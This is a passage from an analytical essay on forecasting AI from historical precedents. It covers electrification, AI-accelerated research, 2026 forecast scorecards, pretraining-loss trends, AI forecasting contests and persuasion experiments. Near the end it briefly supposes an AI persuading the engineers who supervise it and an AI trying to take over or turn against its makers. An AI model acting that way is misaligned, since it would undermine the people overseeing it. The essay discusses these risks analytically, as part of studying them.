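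Their paper gives no probability of disaster. But according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of an argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety study gives the risk only on the assumption that its own reasoning is correct. If *s* is the chance that the reasoning is correct, the overall risk is

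*s* × (the risk if it is correct) + (1 − *s*) × (the risk if it isn't).

For a very small risk, the second part can be much larger than the first. A study of an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York, put the risk from one kind of accident at less than two in a billion a year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3 percent. If a mistake meant a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster, the overall risk would be about three in a million, about 1,500 times the study's figure.

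Ord and colleagues recommend using several independent arguments, so that a mistake in one doesn't undermine the others. They praise Giddings and Mangano for doing this. Giddings and Mangano argue that any black holes the collider made should decay. If they don't decay, they should keep their charge, in which case the Earth or the sun would have stopped similar black holes made by cosmic rays. If they lose their charge, the dense stars show that they are harmless. Even so, Ord and colleagues thought people from outside physics should study the collider further.

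### What electrification still tells us about AI

Several things delayed the electrification of American factories, Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for the slow spread of AI. Suppose AI could redesign a firm's work, and could either train the staff or do the work itself:

| What slowed electrification | What AI could change |
|---|---|
| Managers took decades to learn how to arrange an electric factory | AI could work out a new arrangement quickly, and other firms could copy it |
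| Workers had to learn new methods | AI could teach them or replace them |
| Owners kept old factories that still worked | Very little, where the work needs costly buildings and machines |
| Power stations and new factories took years to build | The planning, but not much of the construction unless robots do it |
| Governments had to pass laws, as Britain did for its national grid | The drafting, but not how long people take to argue and vote |

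Someone who expects AI to spread slowly because firms must redesign work and retrain staff is therefore relying on steps that AI may change. Norton compares an inference that depends on a false background fact to a logical fallacy. The other causes of delay remain, and the precedent still supports inferences from them.

How much AI shortens a change depends on how long each step takes. Suppose the steps happen one after another. If the steps that AI makes *s* times as fast used to take *c* years, and the others take *u* years, the whole change now takes *u* + *c*/*s* years. For example, suppose a change used to take 30 years, and AI makes redesign and training ten times as fast. If redesign and training took 10 of those years, the change still takes 21 years. If they took 25, it takes 7.5.

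David and Wright blamed the delay in American electrification mainly on old factories that still worked, so AI might do relatively little to shorten a similar delay in a steel mill. But British factories caught up quickly by copying American methods, which suggests that learning took much of the time too. A law firm has hardly any machinery to scrap, so electrification is a better precedent for steel mills than for law firms, although courts and regulators could still slow law firms' adoption of AI.

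The car also needed better roads, tyres and brakes, oil refineries and redesigned cities, and building them took up much of its history. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly thinks AI is limited in the same way by the time it takes to supply AI companies with chips, data centres and electric power.

In a conversation with O'Reilly, Narayanan gave an example that is harder to defend. He expects firms to stop adapting their work to standard software, and developers to write software for each team instead. He thinks this will take decades, for reasons that have little to do with how fast AI improves. But AI might do much of this work, such as finding out what a team needs and writing the program. His forecast is plausible only if most of the delay comes from something else, such as managers who can't agree on how their departments should run.

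### AI that speeds up AI research

Robin Hanson uses Douglas Engelbart's team as a precedent for AI that improves itself. That team had to design and build every improvement to its tools, but by 2026, according to *AI is not normal technology*, Claude Code had written about 90 percent of its own code.

Because the building step has changed a great deal, Engelbart's experience is no longer good evidence that AI research will stay at the speed of human programmers. But his team also needed money and many small improvements. AI companies still need both, so his experience is still evidence that one clever idea won't be enough.

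The figure of 90 percent needs care. Claude Code is the program through which a model reads and edits files, and its code is separate from the training that produces the model. Coding is also only part of research. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 40 for writing code, 40 for running experiments on computers, and 20 for choosing the experiments and interpreting the results. If AI's own work takes almost no time, these are the effects of handing over more of it:

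| What AI does | Length of project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 days | None |
| 90 percent of the coding | 64 days | 1.6 times |
| All the coding | 60 days | 1.7 times |
| All the coding, choosing and interpreting | 40 days | 2.5 times |
| The same, and it needs half as many experiments | 20 days | 5 times |

The numbers are invented, but AI companies could replace them with real ones by recording how long each step takes before and after AI takes it over. The table shows why a company could automate nearly all its programming and still do research less than twice as fast. It also shows that the supply of chips is not a fixed limit, because an AI that chose experiments better would need to run fewer experiments. But the easy improvements may run out, as they did in chip design.

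Makrehchi proposes separate tests for some of these steps. One is whether AI systems substantially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight. Another is whether chips, energy and data still limit progress. AI could pass the first test while those limits remained tight, in which case research would speed up without runaway acceleration.

Narayanan told O'Reilly that self-improving AI would not be an exception to the usual pattern of slow adoption. This is plausible for hospitals but much less so for AI companies, which can use a better model on the day they finish it.

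### Where the method can go wrong

The formula for the length of a change assumes that AI leaves the other steps as they were, but speeding up one step can make another slower or faster. If AI designed a thousand promising drugs a day and hospitals could test only as many as before, most of the drugs would wait in a queue. Or AI might pick out the drugs most likely to fail, so that hospitals could skip those trials. Five steps make ten pairs to check, and some effects might appear only when three or more steps change together.

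Pessimists worry most about the effects of faster AI research. Better AI could change steps that now look fixed. It could change construction if it made robots cheap and capable, or law if officials let it make their decisions. So people have to revise the list as AI improves, but anyone who expects a fixed step to change should also explain how that would happen.

People can also pick the change that suits them. A pessimist might call self-improvement the important difference, while an optimist might choose the fact that people design and test AI. Bartha's test doesn't prevent this. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* criticises it for relying on ambiguous terms such as "relevant" and "critical", and the two sides would argue about which differences fit those terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a misleading analogy can perpetuate itself, because people who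 believe it produce data that fit it.

One safeguard is to use lists of causes that someone else drew up for another purpose. Devine (1982) and David and Wright (1999) explained the electrification of factories before today's AI existed, so they can't have chosen their causes to make it look slow. Ord and colleagues suggest another safeguard, in which one team tries to assess a risk objectively, a second tries to show that the danger is real, and each criticises the other's work.

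Neither safeguard helps much with a cause that nobody knows about. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release 4 to 8 megatons of energy, but it released 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. They understood the physics but had left out reactions involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. A second team might have caught that mistake, but not Lord Kelvin's mistake about the age of the Earth. He calculated an age of 20 to 40 million years, less than a hundredth of the real figure, without allowing for heat from radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered.

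Independent arguments are better protection, but they are hard to find for AI. Giddings and Mangano could look at stars that cosmic rays had been hitting for a billion years, but we know of no other world where anyone has built a superintelligence. Electricity, computers and the internet may not be independent precedents for slow change, because people did the thinking in all three cases. If that is what kept the pace slow, AI could break all three patterns at once.

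Any conclusion about AI therefore needs an allowance for mistakes in the argument. Suppose an optimist's reasoning implies a 0.1 percent chance of disaster. The optimist is 90 percent sure that the reasoning is correct and would put the risk at 10 percent if it weren't. The overall risk is then about 1.1 percent, eleven times the first figure. Ord and colleagues note that the same correction lowers very high estimates. If a pessimist's reasoning implies a 95 percent chance of disaster, the same allowance lowers the estimate to 86.5 percent.

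The 10 percent in both sums is a guess, but it matters less as confidence in the reasoning grows. If the optimist checked the steps and became 99 percent sure of them, the overall risk would fall to about 0.2 percent.

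## How forecasts drawn from precedent have fared

By late 2026, people could check several years of AI forecasts against events. Forecasts of what AI could do had mostly been too low, while people who expected it to change the economy slowly had been right so far.

### What AI can do

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but were still too slow. The heads of AI companies were too optimistic, though only a little, since what they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18. Todd also scored himself, and he had been more bullish than most:

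| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
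| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in maths. When he predicted it in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

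The misses in the table are closer to one big surprise than to five separate ones. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last or progress would return to its old pace. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the two. The faster trend lasted, so his forecasts of maths, programming and revenue were all too low. If it had faded, they might all have been too high.

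The best precedent for AI's abilities over this period was AI's own very recent past. It was about as close as a precedent can be, since the same companies had been using much the same methods a few months earlier. But the faster recent trend was only about a year old, and extending it meant ignoring a longer record of slower progress.

Price trends in other technologies would have been a poor guide to AI's price. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of maths, science and games. They found that it had fallen about 13-fold a year, four times faster than the cost of DNA sequencing and 54 times faster than the price of electricity in the century to 1973. If these multiples compare exponential rates, a forecaster who relied on DNA sequencing would have expected the cost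 to fall less than fourfold in two years, when it actually fell about 170-fold.

However, finished work costs more than a test answer. A reader of the article pointed out that a firm also pays for failed attempts, checking and a person to approve the result, and expected the total cost to fall much more slowly. Another reader noted that AI companies lose money, so investors are paying for part of the discount.

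David and Wright attributed the slow electrification of American factories partly to the price of electricity, which stayed high until after 1914. High prices delay AI users much less, but low prices don't remove other obstacles, such as old buildings and managers who are reluctant to reorganise their departments.

### A jump in one measure

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that seem to break with its past. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki argued that companies should use this measure in setting shared safety standards.

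In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Over nine months, the earlier rate would give a fall of about 0.017, while the later rate gives 0.117.

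It is less clear that AI's abilities took a similar turn. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the lines, and reports that two broad indexes of ability show no break at that point. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem. Getting better at this raises test scores but barely affects loss.

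The years before the jump fit that suggestion. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved enormously. He attributes the improvement to later stages of training and the move to models that reason at length before answering. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three of its four measures of ability, apparently because of these reasoning models. Anyone forecasting AI's abilities from the loss trend would have missed most of that progress. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to solve problems and write code.

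The jump may also have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up, having failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then put two years of research into a model finished in about March 2026. Anthropic's loss gives this argument some support. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat, and its fall sped up less clearly in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it, a possibility that Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

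Forecasters who use only AI's own history still have to choose which measure to extrapolate, and in 2026 that choice mattered a great deal.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in retrospect

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether an AI would improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind, as Yudkowsky expected. In 2023, a pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, reviewed the smaller predictions from the debate that events had since tested, and judged that Hanson had probably done a little better. 1a3orn thought Yudkowsky had been right to dismiss Cyc, a huge database of hand-written facts, as a route to intelligence, and to expect AI before computer copies of human brains. Hanson had been closer to the truth about the importance of computing power and about how far one project's advances would help others.

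This was one reader's scoring of side issues, and the main question is still open. Evidence since then gives each man some support. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a working paper by economists at the US Federal Reserve, describes a handful of companies that need massive computing resources, with freely available models improving quickly behind them. That looks more like Hanson's picture than like one project far ahead of the rest. But the paper also reports that people are using AI coding tools to speed up AI research, which is the beginning of the process Yudkowsky had in mind. If gw is right, ordinary human research explains the jump in OpenAI's loss, so the jump isn't evidence of that process.

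Hanson's projection that the world economy would start doubling every few weeks has not come true either, though two of the five dates he gave have not yet passed.

### The economy

The continuity view has done much better on the economy than cautious forecasters did on AI's abilities. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman reports that Americans are spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centres and their equipment. That already exceeds spending in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes a projection that the build-out will average 3.63 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than railways, highways or telecoms took in their booms.

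Yet Furman estimates that this building has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent counting the stock market boom that came with it. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Spending above the earlier trend reached 1.3 percent of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output.

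Furman's estimate measures the effect of building data centres and of rising share prices. People use the history of electricity to predict a different effect, that AI will make workers more productive. Furman describes the signs of this as "debatable and not large".

The evidence on productivity is similar. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports Furman's calculation that American output per hour has grown by an average of 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019. Growth at that rate adds up to roughly 14 percent by mid-2026. Furman thinks AI may have contributed about half a percentage point of that total, or about a thirtieth. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, thinks AI has raised productivity in some fields but doesn't explain the overall growth of 2024 and 2025. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup in productivity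 mostly began before generative AI spread.

Furman still expects AI to help raise productivity growth from about 1.5 to 2.5 percent a year. He estimates that perhaps a tenth of firms have learned to use it well. Most have barely started, and some have become less productive because they hired people to experiment with it. American factory owners went through something similar before productivity surged in the 1920s.

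AI adoption looks fast or slow depending on the measure. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and Todd notes that people used AI for 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4 percent. But Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use it lightly or not at all. Electric motors also spread slowly at first. Sixteen years after manufacturers first put one in a factory, steam still supplied about 80 percent of the power for machinery. ChatGPT is only four years old, and AI is probably ahead of where the motor was at that age, though share of tasks and share of horsepower are different measures.

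The AI companies' revenue shows how both records can be true. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion a year, which easily beat the forecasts but equals only about 0.3 percent of American GDP.

The slow economic effect is weak evidence about who is right about AI in general, because people on nearly every side expected it. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. Yudkowsky has long expected the world economy to stay on its usual path until the world ends. The figures are evidence against the prediction that AI would transform the economy by 2026.

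### Forecasting elections and other events

Narayanan and Kapoor's two predictions about human limits more clearly distinguish their view from that of their critics. One was that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a contest between ten professional forecasters from Metaculus and a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points a question. If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. The AI team had improved very quickly:

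| Season | AI team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Other results are similar. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) thinks AI is now close to the best human forecasters, though he had written a year earlier that it couldn't compete with them. He works with an AI forecasting company, but he also cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found in July that AI had probably matched skilled people on the institute's own test. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions.

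*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a start-up founder's claim that his system turned $35 into $2 million on a betting site in seven months. Alexander believes him, but founders whose systems lost everything have less reason to publicize their results.

The prediction that AI would not meaningfully outdo people at forecasting has held so far, but only narrowly, because AI systems have now drawn level. The next few seasons will be a better test. Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already near the limit of how well anyone can foresee the events being forecast. If they are right, the AI systems should level off at about their present score. If the systems instead pull several points ahead and stay there, that would show that the events are more predictable than human scores suggested.

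Even then, Narayanan and Kapoor, who count tools as part of human ability, could say that people with AI tools would do just as well. To test that, Metaculus would have to let the professionals use the best AI systems and see whether their forecasts were better than the systems' own.

### Persuasion

The other prediction was that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing it.

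Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions, who had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and stood to win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Among volunteers who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a person.

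The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but this didn't significantly improve their results. The AI had been writing about 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, the gap closed and it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that computers beat people at chess because fast calculation helps there, but they put persuasion in a different category. Speed also helped with persuasion, at least in these conversations, which counts against that distinction.

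But changing your mind about a policy isn't acting against your own interests. Another of the experiments did measure action, and in it AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did. The donors gave up money, but those who care about children may be glad they did. An experiment on scams would test the prediction much more directly. Felix Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. Getting people to harm themselves would usually take manipulation, and Hackenburg and colleagues didn't compare how well AI and people manipulate.

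In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, it quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. They conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument.

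That result is reassuring about elections, but it doesn't test the prediction either, because no trained person tried the same thing and the chatbot didn't try to make anyone act against their interests. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI's success in experiments has carried over to the real world. The prediction therefore remains untested, although AI has clearly beaten trained people at ordinary persuasion.

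People who worry about losing control of AI have in mind an AI that persuades the few people who supervise it. An engineer whose job is to read what an AI writes can't ignore it the way a voter can ignore a chatbot. We can't learn much about how such an attempt would go from an election or an eight-week study of ordinary users.

### What has not happened yet

These forecasts bear mainly on whether and how soon anyone will build an AI able to take over. Faster progress than expected is a reason to think such a system will come sooner. None of the forecasts was about whether it would try to take over, or whether people could stop it.

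The superforecasters from the 2022 tournament raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.225 to 1 percent when they assumed that very powerful AI would exist by 2070. If recent progress made them certain that such AI would exist by then, their estimate should rise to about 1 percent. To go higher, they would have to change their minds about what happens after such AI arrives, and test scores and revenue are weak evidence about that.

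Asking whoever has forecast best doesn't help much either. Superforecasters have the best record on world events but did worst on AI. The heads of AI companies did well on the speed of progress, but they nearly always predict fast progress, and progress was fast in this period. They have no record of forecasting whether an AI would turn against its makers. AI forecasters don't solve the problem either. Alexander says it is an open question how much their skill declines on unusual kinds of questions, and nobody can score their forecasts of extinction.

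Barnett, Barak, and Narayanan and Kapoor all expect people to keep control of AI partly because they will have time to notice and correct faults, so the pace of progress matters to their argument. Over the past two years AI's abilities have arrived earlier than almost anyone forecast, while most firms have changed about as slowly as the history of electricity would suggest. Slow change in firms protects workers from sudden upheaval, but if governments and regulators are just as slow, they will have less time than they expected to prepare for each new system.
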